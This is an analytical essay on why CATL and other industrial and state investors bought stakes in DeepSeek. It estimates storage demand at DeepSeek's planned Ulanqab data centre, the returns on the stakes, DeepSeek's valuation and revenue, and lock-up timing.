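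Bloomberg reported in late July that DeepSeek wants the project to add 1 gigawatt of capacity, partly in its own building and partly in leased space, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026). DeepSeek aims to have some of this running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. It has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, but one of its job advertisements mentions building a gigawatt-scale campus.

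In September Bloomberg's sources added that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) said the chips would answer users' requests and DeepSeek had no plans to train models on them. That should reduce the need for batteries to smooth power demand, because training causes the sharpest swings. The chips alone would cost more than 40 billion yuan at the prices quoted in September, according to 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026).

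The schedule could slip. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push* reported that Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order because advanced memory is scarce. Land is also short in Ulanqab, where some signed projects are still waiting to start. In mid-October, 凤凰网's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026) still described DeepSeek's site as a plan.

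### How much storage the site might need

Cheap electricity is one of Ulanqab's main attractions. Data centres there pay about 0.35 to 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while 刘溪禾 put the usual price in eastern China above 0.6 yuan. The regional government owns the western Inner Mongolia grid, which includes the city, so it can more easily let wind and solar farms supply a data centre over their own lines. Power bought this way can cost as little as 0.28 yuan. 刘溪禾 calculated that a 1-gigawatt site running at 80% of capacity would save nearly 500 million yuan a year by buying it instead of grid power.

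Supplying DeepSeek directly could bring CATL a large battery order. Running the whole gigawatt on batteries for four hours would take 4 gigawatt-hours of storage. At CATL's average 2025 price, that would cost about 2.1 billion yuan, or roughly four years of the savings.

However, local practice suggests a smaller order. Computing companies in western Inner Mongolia already get 83% of their electricity from green sources through electricity trading, according to an official document that 虎嗅网 cited. DeepSeek could therefore meet the government's 80% target without storing any power itself.

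The data-centre operator 中金数据 has a direct-supply project in Ulanqab with 300 megawatts of wind and solar generation but only 45 megawatts of storage. At full output it expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours of its own green power a year, about 70% of its needs. That implies an average load of about 138 megawatts. With the same ratio of storage to average load, a 1-gigawatt site would have about 325 megawatts of storage, or 1.3 gigawatt-hours if the batteries ran for four hours.

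DeepSeek might not choose the batteries. Inner Mongolia plans local power networks around its computing zones, with new wind, solar and storage projects connected directly to them. The developers of those projects may buy the batteries, and CATL's stake in DeepSeek would give them no reason to prefer CATL.

### Possible suppliers

No published contract names CATL, Zhongheng Electric or VNET as a supplier to DeepSeek at Ulanqab. This is only weak evidence against a future order, because DeepSeek may not need the equipment until 2027. But it does mean that the claim that CATL has secured DeepSeek as a customer is unsupported.

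Zhongheng Electric could win business there on merit. 虎嗅网 reported that the company held about 31% of the Chinese market for HVDC equipment in AI computing centres in 2025, more than any competitor. Its orders are also growing. *中恒电气HVDC卡位宁德时代 合作落地打开成长空间* (中财网, 2026) put the company's contract liabilities, mostly advance payments from customers, at 405 million yuan, up 153% in a year, but did not mention DeepSeek among those customers.

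An order for Zhongheng Electric would add little to CATL's profits. In the first nine months of 2026, Zhongheng earned 81 million yuan on revenue of 1.85 billion, a net margin of 4.4%. CATL indirectly owns 17.4% of Zhongheng, so at that margin its share of the profit from a 1 billion yuan HVDC order would be less than 8 million yuan.

CATL might also get storage orders through VNET, which signed up in August to build a 2-gigawatt computing centre in Ulanqab. DeepSeek wants to lease part of VNET's capacity, and VNET might choose CATL's storage for a building that DeepSeek rents. But four other operators signed up that month for a further 4.3 gigawatts in the same district, and DeepSeek could lease from any of them.

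CATL would also face strong competition to supply DeepSeek's own data centres. The energy company Envision opened a data-centre campus in Ulanqab on 6 August, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and a power and storage system of its own design, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Huawei, which is to supply the chips, also makes data-centre power systems and battery storage.

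### Whether a shareholder has an advantage

Liang's choice of investors is the first reason to think CATL could have influence at DeepSeek. The DoNews column argued that money alone was not enough to become an investor, and that DeepSeek wanted companies that could help it later. Tencent could bring users, and CATL could bring electricity. Competition for places was fierce. According to 虎嗅网, one investor with 3 billion yuan to offer reached an executive at High-Flyer through a personal contact and got only an email address for submitting documents. If Liang picked CATL over so many others, DeepSeek should at least listen to CATL's salespeople.

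CATL may also learn of DeepSeek's needs early. Investors have access to DeepSeek's accounts, so CATL could see when spending on buildings is about to rise, and a supplier who hears of a project at the design stage can influence the specification. CATL could also cite a DeepSeek contract when selling to other data-centre operators. A 4-gigawatt-hour system for DeepSeek would be more than 100 times as large as the one at SenseTime's data centre in Shanghai, and other operators would notice it.

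However, CATL has no votes or board seat, and Liang would be letting an investor influence his decisions if he bought its batteries for any reason other than price or quality. DeepSeek also competes on price, so it has good reason to take the best offer on power equipment, whoever makes it. When it released its V4.1 Flash model in September, it cut the off-peak charge to 4 yuan per million output tokens.

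Tesla's sales to the AI developer xAI show how much business a much closer tie can bring. 虎嗅网 cited a satellite-image count of about 720 Tesla Megapack batteries at xAI's supercomputing sites. At about 3.9 megawatt-hours each, they would hold 2.8 gigawatt-hours. But Elon Musk runs both companies, whereas Zeng has no say in what DeepSeek buys. CATL's stake might win it an order if its offer were about as good as a rival's, but probably not if its offer were worse.

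### How many batteries would repay the investment

If DeepSeek failed and its shares became worthless, CATL would have to sell an enormous amount of extra storage to make up for the loss. At a round price of 0.5 yuan per watt-hour and a gross margin of 25%, it would earn 0.125 yuan per watt-hour:

15 billion yuan ÷ 0.125 yuan per watt-hour = 120 gigawatt-hours

That would equip 300 data centres with 400 megawatt-hours each, the amount that runs a 100-megawatt site for four hours.

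CATL's actual figures for 2025 give a similar result. It sold 121 gigawatt-hours of storage batteries for about 62.4 billion yuan, at a gross margin of 26.71% (陆, 2026, *首获欧洲钠电储能订单，宁德时代签署5GWh钠电储能战略合作协议*). The average price was about 0.52 yuan per watt-hour, of which 0.138 yuan remained after production costs.

Margins have fallen since. If the price has not changed and storage now earns the 20.69% gross margin that CATL reported for the whole company in the third quarter of 2026, gross profit is about 0.107 yuan per watt-hour. Net profit is lower because it also subtracts research, overheads and tax. By 虎嗅网's rough calculation, CATL made about 0.082 yuan of net profit per watt-hour of batteries in that quarter.

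| Basis | Profit per watt-hour | Sales to recover the group's 15 billion yuan | Sales to recover CATL's own 5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 0.125 yuan | 120 GWh | 40 GWh |
| 2025 price and storage margin | 0.138 yuan | 109 GWh | 36 GWh |
| 2025 price, third-quarter 2026 company margin | 0.107 yuan | 140 GWh | 47 GWh |
| Third-quarter 2026 net profit | 0.082 yuan | 183 GWh | 61 GWh |

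The last column is the fairer test for CATL's shareholders, because the listed company would earn the profit on any batteries but probably supplied only about a third of the money. It would still need to equip 90 to 150 of the 100-megawatt sites.

DeepSeek could provide only a small part of this. Even if it bought 4 gigawatt-hours of batteries for Ulanqab, all from CATL, the profit would be 330 to 550 million yuan, or 7% to 11% of the listed company's investment. A system sized according to local practice would be smaller and bring in about a third as much.

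The rest would have to come from sales to other data centres, and only sales that CATL would have missed without the stake count. CLSA forecasts that Chinese AI data centres will add 125 gigawatt-hours of storage demand over five years. To recover its own 5 billion yuan, CATL would have to win between 29% and 49% of that demand because of its connection with DeepSeek, on top of whatever it would have won anyway.

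CATL gets much larger orders from other customers. In April it agreed to supply HyperStrong with 60 gigawatt-hours of sodium-ion batteries over three years. *宁德时代将向荷兰Return集团供应10GWh储能系统* (东方财富网, 2026) reported on 4 December that CATL had agreed to supply the Dutch group Return with 10 gigawatt-hours of storage, two and a half times the most that DeepSeek's site is likely to need. The reports of these two deals don't mention CATL buying shares in either customer.

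### The paper gain

The CATL group's conduct suggests that it was not waiting for orders from DeepSeek. In July, 舒书 (2026) predicted in *DeepSeek的悖论* that Tencent and CATL would keep adding to their stakes if business cooperation with DeepSeek succeeded. The CATL group put in twice as much money that autumn, before anyone had published a cooperation agreement. This is easier to explain as a bet on DeepSeek's value than as a plan to sell it batteries.

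So far the investment has gained value on paper. DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan after the first round. The reported valuation of 615.5 billion after the second round implies about 510 billion before the new money came in, a rise of 46% in less than five months. The registry figures imply about 500 billion, a rise of 43%. Only the money invested in the first round has gained, because second-round investors paid the new price.

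The table uses the lower, registry-based valuation of 605.5 billion yuan after the second round. The figure for CATL's own share is based on the assumption that two of the three second-round funds supplied nearly all the money.

| | Paid | Value at the second-round price | Paper gain | DeepSeek valuation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATL group | 15 billion yuan | about 17.1 billion | 14% | about 530 billion |
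| CATL itself | about 5 billion yuan | about 6.5 billion | 30% | about 470 billion |

CATL has done better than the group because about 70% of its own money went in at the lower price. Its gain of about 1.5 billion yuan is nearly three times the most it could expect to earn from supplying all the storage at Ulanqab. Although CATL's percentage gain is higher than 23%, a 23% fall in DeepSeek's value would erase it. A 12% fall would put the group as a whole at a loss.

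DeepSeek negotiated the price with its investors, and no public market has tested it. The CATL group supplied nearly a tenth of the money in the round, which raised the value of the shares the group already held. Nearly 30 investors took part, so the price did not reflect CATL's judgment alone, but many of them are industrial companies that may have accepted a high price in the hope of other benefits.

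### What DeepSeek earns

DeepSeek's revenue is tiny relative to its valuation. The Information reported in August that the company took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and recorded a net loss. At that average monthly pace, its valuation in the second round would be more than 700 times its annual revenue.

In July, The Information had given a more favourable estimate of DeepSeek's annualised revenue, between $400 million and nearly $500 million. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. At the higher figure, DeepSeek would be worth about 180 times its annualised revenue.

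The two figures are hard to reconcile. Even at the lower rate, two months would bring in about 450 million yuan, nearly the whole seven-month total. The annualised figure may reflect a short burst of sales, or payments that DeepSeek had not yet counted as revenue. Growth was very fast either way, but the August figure is a more reliable measure of what DeepSeek had earned.

DeepSeek would need about 30 billion yuan of revenue a year to be worth 605 billion yuan at 20 times sales, which would still be a high multiple for most companies. That revenue would be nine times the highest annualised figure. DeepSeek would also have to pay for hardware, and the Huawei chips planned for Ulanqab alone would cost about twelve years of revenue at the July rate.

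Liang has reportedly argued that DeepSeek can be very profitable and still release its models openly. According to remarks quoted by 舒书, he thinks DeepSeek can price its service to recover its hardware costs in ten months. Machines that last about five years would then earn back their cost six times over. 舒书 objected that this works only if enough paying customers keep the machines busy. Chinese computing centres are often underused. According to 虎嗅网, a Tencent Cloud manager put the average use of their AI chips below 30%.

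### When CATL could sell

A stock-market listing would give CATL's stake a public price and could release CATL from the five-year lock-up. The Information reported in July that DeepSeek hoped to list in Shanghai in 2027. In September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, that month. According to market reports cited by Liu, the company plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026.

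Unnamed sources reported these plans, and Liang has said that DeepSeek was in no hurry to list. CITIC Securities has its own interest in a high price, because its investment arm owns about 7.65% of Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round partnership.

Even if DeepSeek listed, CATL could not sell for a year, because Chinese company law bars shareholders who bought before a listing from selling sooner. If DeepSeek listed in 2027, CATL could sell in 2028 at the earliest. Without a listing, CATL cannot sell its first-round stake until the middle of 2031. It may also need Liang's cooperation to sell, since his company makes the decisions for both partnerships.

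By then the price may be much lower. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two rival model developers that had already listed, fell sharply in 2026. The Information attributed this partly to early investors selling when their lock-ups ended, 智东西 reported. DeepSeek could face the same problem on a larger scale. Its two investor partnerships own about 24% of the company, worth some 145 billion yuan at the second-round price. If many of their investors could sell at the same time, CATL would compete with them for buyers.

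舒书 saw a similar danger at the end of the five years, when investors may want to sell just as employees' share options become available to sell. Investment firms are the most likely to sell quickly because they have to return money to their own backers. CATL can wait, which is an advantage if the valuation falls and DeepSeek later recovers.

### How CATL's investors reacted

There is little sign that CATL's investors valued the stake. The company's Shenzhen shares peaked on 7 May, two weeks before reports first linked it to DeepSeek, and later fell. The fall does not show that shareholders disliked the investment, because they had a more obvious worry in CATL's lower earnings on each battery, the subject of the first question on the October results call.

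虎嗅网 cited the computer maker Lenovo as a precedent for winning investors over with an AI story. Lenovo's market value rose from around HK$110 billion early in 2026 to more than HK$460 billion at its peak in September. But Lenovo had sales to support the story, with AI-related revenue growing by 60% in the latest quarter and making up 35% of the total.

CATL has reported nothing comparable, and the stake is too small to change its results by itself. If DeepSeek doubled in value from the second-round price, the listed company would gain about 6.5 billion yuan, equal to four weeks of profit at its third-quarter rate.

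## What other industrial companies gain from stakes in Chinese model developers

CATL was one of about fifteen companies with businesses of their own that put money into DeepSeek's second round. The others included a phone maker, a carmaker, two state telecoms operators and several chip companies, and none of them got votes through the partnership. A company like these could want a stake in a model developer for five reasons:

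- A customer: the developer, or one of its suppliers, buys the investor's products.
- Access to a model: the investor can use the developer's models in its own products or operations on better terms than other companies get.
- Knowledge: the investor learns before its competitors where the technology is going.
- A financial return: the shares rise in value.
- Good standing with the state: officials look kindly on a company that backs a national priority.

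Each of these is a reason to buy shares only if the company could not get the same benefit as easily without owning them. That condition is hard to meet with DeepSeek because its models are open.

### What the others paid

The registry gives each investor's percentage of Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round partnership, but not the amount each paid. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, published the full list. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653%, and the table estimates the other investors' payments at the same rate.

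| Investor | Business | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Implied payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | apps, games and cloud services | 9.57% | 10 |
| China Mobile | telecoms and cloud services | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| China Telecom | telecoms and cloud services | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| vivo | phones | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Midea | home appliances | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Geely | cars | 0.96% | 1.0 |
| GigaDevice | chip design | 1.43% | 1.5 |
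| Shixi fund linked to GigaDevice | chip investment | over 3.3% | about 3.5 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | chip manufacturing | 1.60% | 1.7 |

These sums are consistent with the figures obtained by The Information, which, according to 智东西, reported 1 to 3 billion yuan each for vivo, Midea, Geely and several similar companies.

The Information also named the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors, but none of the 31 new partners has CXMT in its name. CXMT and Zhu may have invested through the Shixi fund. The investment firm behind the fund has ties to GigaDevice, and a June 2026 GigaDevice filing shows that Zhu is also that company's chairman.

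Other companies took part through funds. Monolith's fund raised money from 13 listed companies, including the drinks chain Mixue and the chip designer MetaX. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家* described a 1.65-billion-yuan fund that the Hengdian group, a conglomerate in Zhejiang province, set up with other local businesses. The fund's 16 partners include makers of kitchen appliances, chemicals and socks.

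According to the same article, DeepSeek set conditions for investors in September. They had to have an industrial or listed-company background, commit at least 100 million yuan per fund partner, and state in writing what data and business cooperation they could offer. DeepSeek can't have applied the minimum strictly, because nine of the Hengdian fund's limited partners committed less, four of them from outside the Hengdian group. STAR Market Daily's own reporting supports the claim that DeepSeek sought industrial cooperation.

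The written statement set out what the investor would do for DeepSeek, but no report describes DeepSeek making a matching promise to its investors.

### A model that anyone can download

Geely was using DeepSeek's technology long before it bought a share. According to 巨潮WAVE, the carmaker wrote in results published in March 2025 that it had connected its own Xingrui model to DeepSeek's open model. The licence for DeepSeek's R1 lets companies use the model commercially and build their own models from it. A company that does not want to run the model itself can pay DeepSeek for each request.

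Paying to use a model is also far cheaper than buying shares in its developer. Suppose Geely had 10 million cars on the road, each giving 20 spoken replies a day of about 100 tokens. At DeepSeek's September off-peak price of 4 yuan per million output tokens, the replies would cost 80,000 yuan a day, or about 29 million a year. The 1 billion yuan that Geely invested would cover that for 34 years. Geely would also have to pay for the text the model reads, but not enough to make buying shares in DeepSeek a sensible way to get a voice assistant.

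The telecoms operators had even less need of a stake to get the models. China's industry ministry announced in February 2025 that all three big operators were offering DeepSeek's open models through their services. An operator can host such a model on its own machines and charge customers for the computing without paying DeepSeek. But their shares give China Mobile and China Telecom a claim on the profits DeepSeek makes from customers who use its service directly.

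Tencent is the hardest case for the objection, because it invested the most and also develops its own models. According to the DoNews column, Tencent invested because those models were weak. It had over a billion users on WeChat and its older messaging app QQ, but its Hunyuan models lagged behind those of DeepSeek and ByteDance. Weak models do not by themselves explain why Tencent bought shares, however, since WeChat's search function and Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao were already using DeepSeek by early 2026, before the investment.

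Tencent was also reducing its reliance on outside models when it invested. According to Dolphin Research's transcript of the first-quarter results call, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that people were using Hunyuan 3.0 at least ten times as much as its predecessor. WeChat, which had used parts of Hunyuan 2.0, had moved to the new version. On the August call, management said that WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI assistant for office tasks, chooses among models from several developers. Hunyuan would be one of them, but it would have to perform well enough to be used.

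A company with this strategy wants several good models to exist, whoever makes them, and DeepSeek gives Tencent a fallback if its own work goes badly. That risk became clearer in November, when Lau told analysts on the third-quarter call that limits on both renting and building computing capacity might delay Tencent's next Hunyuan model. Yuanbao had also fallen short of Tencent's initial expectations, and the company had cut spending on it sharply.

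Tencent's two investments in DeepSeek came to 20 billion yuan, more than it spent on its new AI products in 2025. KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* reported that Tencent spent 18 billion on those products, which include Hunyuan and Yuanbao. But the company expected to more than double its own AI spending in 2026, and its capital spending in the first nine months of the year reached 166 billion, so it was adding DeepSeek to a large programme of its own.

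Such insurance works only if a stake helps DeepSeek survive and keep releasing good models. Tencent supplied nearly a tenth of the money in the second round, so its contribution mattered somewhat. DeepSeek had more willing investors than it could accept, so it would easily have replaced Geely, which supplied less than 1%.

### What a stake might add

A shareholder might still get benefits that don't come with downloading a model. DeepSeek's engineers could help it adapt a model to its products, or let it test a new model before release. The two companies could also agree on long-term prices or build a product together. 巨潮WAVE argued that such work needs a stable relationship because both sides must accept the cost of failed attempts. It also argued that DeepSeek would choose its shareholders first as partners.

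The best evidence that these stakes lead to business cooperation is one sentence from an unnamed source. STAR Market Daily reported that some of the internet platforms in the second round would work with DeepSeek on business projects. It did not say which platforms, what they would do or whether they could have made the same agreements without investing. The newspaper also found that most industrial investors cared more about possible cooperation than the purely financial investors did. That supports cooperation as a motive, though the investors may not get what they expect.

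DeepSeek's behaviour gives them reason for doubt. Some investors asked through their fund managers for better terms and learned there was almost no room to negotiate. Liang had also told investors in May that DeepSeek only wanted to make its models more intelligent, and adapting a model to a washing machine does not obviously serve that aim. DeepSeek might make an exception for a large company with useful data, and the written statements suggest it was looking for such companies.

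The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, made a much clearer deal with the French model developer Mistral. In September 2025 it put 1.3 billion euros into Mistral's 1.7-billion-euro funding round and received about 11% of the company. On the same day, the companies announced a partnership to use Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which gave it an advisory role in decisions about strategy and technology.

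Mistral also releases many of its models openly, so ASML could have used those without investing. It paid for a working relationship and a chance to be heard. The CATL group has invested more in DeepSeek, about $2.2 billion compared with ASML's $1.5 billion. Yet its stake is about a quarter as large, and it has no comparable seat. This is probably largely because ASML had more bargaining power, since it supplied three quarters of Mistral's round, while the CATL group supplied a tenth of each of DeepSeek's rounds.

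Alibaba's investment in Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, was tied more directly to sales than CATL's investment in DeepSeek. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. According to press reports, part of that sum was credits for Alibaba's cloud services, which a model developer needs in large amounts. Moonshot has to spend those credits with Alibaba, while DeepSeek can spend CATL's cash on anyone's equipment.

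Both cases show that an industrial investor can obtain a commercial agreement along with its shares. They also make it more significant that DeepSeek and CATL have published no such agreement. ASML announced its partnership and investment together, whereas CATL has had since June to announce a partnership with DeepSeek and has not.

### CATL's own use of AI

CATL could use a good model in its laboratories and factories, regardless of what it sells to data centres. Designing a battery cell means choosing materials, thicknesses and shapes that together determine how much energy the cell holds, how fast it charges and how long it lasts. Ageing tests can take months, and software that rules out poor designs early saves much of that time.

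CATL already has such software. In January 2026, according to a 巨潮WAVE essay, the company described a platform for designing cells that a specialist team runs using past battery designs and test data. The essay distinguished between helping a researcher find information and producing a cell that a factory can make. A general language model can help find information with little preparation. When it is used to design cells, its proposals must be consistent with the chemistry, and engineers must test them and take responsibility for them.

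The scarce input for this work is CATL's test data, which CATL already owns. Because DeepSeek's models are open, CATL can run them on its own computers and train them further without showing the data to anyone, so it doesn't need the stake even for the most secret part of the work. What CATL offered DeepSeek is not public, but if DeepSeek's request for data support applied to CATL, the investment could even hurt CATL, since improvements that DeepSeek learned from its data might reach its competitors in the next open model.

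CATL was using AI in manufacturing before High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023. In 2021, the World Economic Forum added the company's Ningde plant to its list of advanced "lighthouse" factories, crediting AI, data analysis and networked computing with raising labour productivity by 75%. Factory systems of this kind mostly inspect images and sensor readings, a task for which large language models are often poorly suited.

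Even a small cut in production costs would save CATL a lot of money. Its third-quarter revenue and gross margin imply production costs of about 131 billion yuan, or more than 520 billion a year at that rate. Cutting these by 0.1% would save over 500 million yuan every year, about as much as CATL could expect to earn in total from supplying all the storage at DeepSeek's planned Ulanqab site. If DeepSeek's engineers helped CATL achieve such a saving sooner, that would be a better commercial reason for the stake than battery sales.

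But no published source says that they have done so, or that CATL's design platform uses DeepSeek at all. BYD and other battery makers can download the same models. The stake would give CATL an advantage over them only if it brought help that DeepSeek refuses to non-shareholders.

Only some of the investors would benefit from better factories, which would raise the profits of the listed company. That company supplied a small part of the group's second-round money. According to STAR Market Daily's list, the Yiyuan fund holds 4.92% of the partnership, Shenyuan 4.44% and Zeyuan 0.20%. These shares imply that CATL's subsidiaries supplied about 1.5 billion yuan through the first two funds and at most 0.2 billion more through Zeyuan.

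### Chip makers and the search for a customer

The chip companies have the most obvious reason to want DeepSeek as a customer. DeepSeek's largest known expense is computing hardware, and US export controls push it towards Chinese suppliers. SMIC manufactures chips that other companies design, and CXMT makes the memory that processors need. Liu noted that semiconductor investors are closely linked to the supply of computing power, while phone and appliance makers control the devices on which people would use a model.

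However, most of these companies would supply DeepSeek only indirectly. A model developer buys finished servers or processors, and the processor company decides who makes the chip and which memory goes with it. DeepSeek's reported order for at least 160,000 AI chips would go to Huawei, and Huawei would be the customer for any parts that SMIC or CXMT supplied.

Huawei has by far the largest known order from DeepSeek, worth more than 40 billion yuan. It apparently won the order without buying shares, since it is not among DeepSeek's reported investors in either round. Huawei had an advanced Chinese chip to sell when such chips were scarce. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek chooses suppliers for what they can deliver.

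GigaDevice's earlier investment in CXMT shows that a small stake can accompany a trading relationship. In a March 2024 filing, GigaDevice said it would put another 1.5 billion yuan into CXMT's parent company, bringing its total holding to about 1.88%. It said the two companies had steadily deepened their cooperation in memory chips since its first investment in 2020, and it also mentioned regular transactions with CXMT over the previous year.

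Zhu is chairman of both chip companies, and GigaDevice had to treat the deal as a related-party transaction. His position and the fit between the companies' products could explain both the cooperation and the stake. CATL's group owns a larger percentage of DeepSeek, but CATL has no such link to Liang, so its investment may not lead to similar cooperation.

China Mobile and China Telecom could rent DeepSeek data-centre space or computing power, or sell it network connections. They could also sell DeepSeek's services to their many existing business customers. Reports on the investor list describe these links as possibilities and mention no contract that accompanied the investment.

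### Knowledge, and a hedge against cheap models

Companies planning products several years ahead would like to know what the next models will be able to do. That knowledge could help a carmaker decide how powerful a computer to put in its cars, or a memory maker decide how much capacity to build. CATL could use it to judge how fast data centres will grow and how sharply their power demand will swing.

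Investors in DeepSeek seem to learn little of this. TrendForce also reported that first-round investors receive privileged financial information, but that doesn't necessarily include anything about research. Investors considering the second round received few documents, according to STAR Market Daily, and 钛媒体 wrote that there was no report from due diligence, the usual examination of a company before an investment. The apparent leak of Liang's remarks in July gave him another reason to say less.

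DeepSeek gives away much of its technical knowledge by releasing models openly, so engineers at any company can examine and test them. A shareholder's advantage is therefore limited to what it learns before a release, and ASML's committee seat gives better access to that kind of information.

A financial return is the one gain that plainly requires a stake. It is also the easiest motive to see for investors such as the sock maker and the drinks chain, which sell nothing that DeepSeek needs in quantity. 钛媒体 put DeepSeek's price at nearly 90 times annualised revenue, assuming revenue of about $1 billion a year. That is lower than the multiples based on the summer's figures, but still very high. Some investors thought it too high, and STAR Market Daily reported that one candidate decided to wait after working out the expected return after taxes and other costs.

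The shares can also hedge an industrial company against changes in the price of AI. 巨潮WAVE described a future in which general models become so cheap that most of the profit goes to companies that have customers and deliver the finished product. Geely and Midea would then benefit from cheap AI, but their DeepSeek shares would lose value. If a few model developers instead became powerful enough to charge high prices, Geely and Midea would pay more for AI but would own part of a developer that gained.

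A stake in a model developer is a small hedge for most industrial companies. CATL needs it less than a software company does, because expensive AI would hardly threaten a battery maker. Tencent faces a larger danger, since a very good assistant from another company could take over tasks that people now do inside WeChat.

### The state's share and its votes

State investors supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first round and about 27% in the second, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by 智东西. The registry supports the second figure. If they paid the same rate as Tencent, China Mobile and the investment arm of CITIC Securities each put in about 8 billion yuan, a fund linked to China Life 5 billion, China Telecom 3 billion and funds linked to the investment bank CICC 2 billion. The national AI fund reportedly added 1 billion. These total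 27 billion yuan, just under 26% of the round. Including the fund linked to SMIC, which The Information describes as state-owned, brings the share to 27%.

The state got very little formal power for this money. State investors together now own about 5% of DeepSeek, but they hold nearly all of it through the partnership whose votes Liang's company controls. Only the national AI fund holds a direct stake, of about 0.4% after both rounds, assuming that it bought directly again in the autumn. One state investor reportedly stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through the partnership, and DeepSeek did not change the arrangement for it.

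The government can influence DeepSeek without owning a share, by regulating the company, approving its data centres and deciding which chips it may import.

Some evidence suggests that private companies invested partly to please the government, though this is harder to establish. STAR Market Daily found that many investors had invested partly to support Chinese AI models. The timing also fits, because reports named the national AI fund as a possible lead investor on 6 May, more than two weeks before CATL's plan became public. A company that read those reports could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted the round to succeed.

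CATL also has much to gain from the government's goodwill. The new battery tax alone could cost CATL nearly as much each quarter as its subsidiary paid for its first-round stake.

The order of the investments suggests that policy was not the main motive. Tencent, CATL, JD.com and NetEase supplied about 21 billion yuan in the first round, when the state's share was tiny. Most of the state's money came later, at a much higher price. It is also hard to explain why companies competed to invest if they were acting out of duty. DeepSeek rejected one investor that several fund managers had hoped to bring in, and a company that only wanted to show loyalty could have backed a developer that was easier to invest in.

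No published account reports that an official asked CATL to invest. The June investment did not spare CATL the battery tax in September, but this is weak evidence against the idea that CATL invested to win official favour, since the government could hardly exempt one battery maker from a tax on the whole industry. Official favour might also take a form that outsiders never see, such as a quicker permit or a friendlier hearing in a dispute. Winning favour is a plausible motive for every large private company on the list, including CATL, so it cannot explain why CATL's group invested ten times as much as Geely in the same round.
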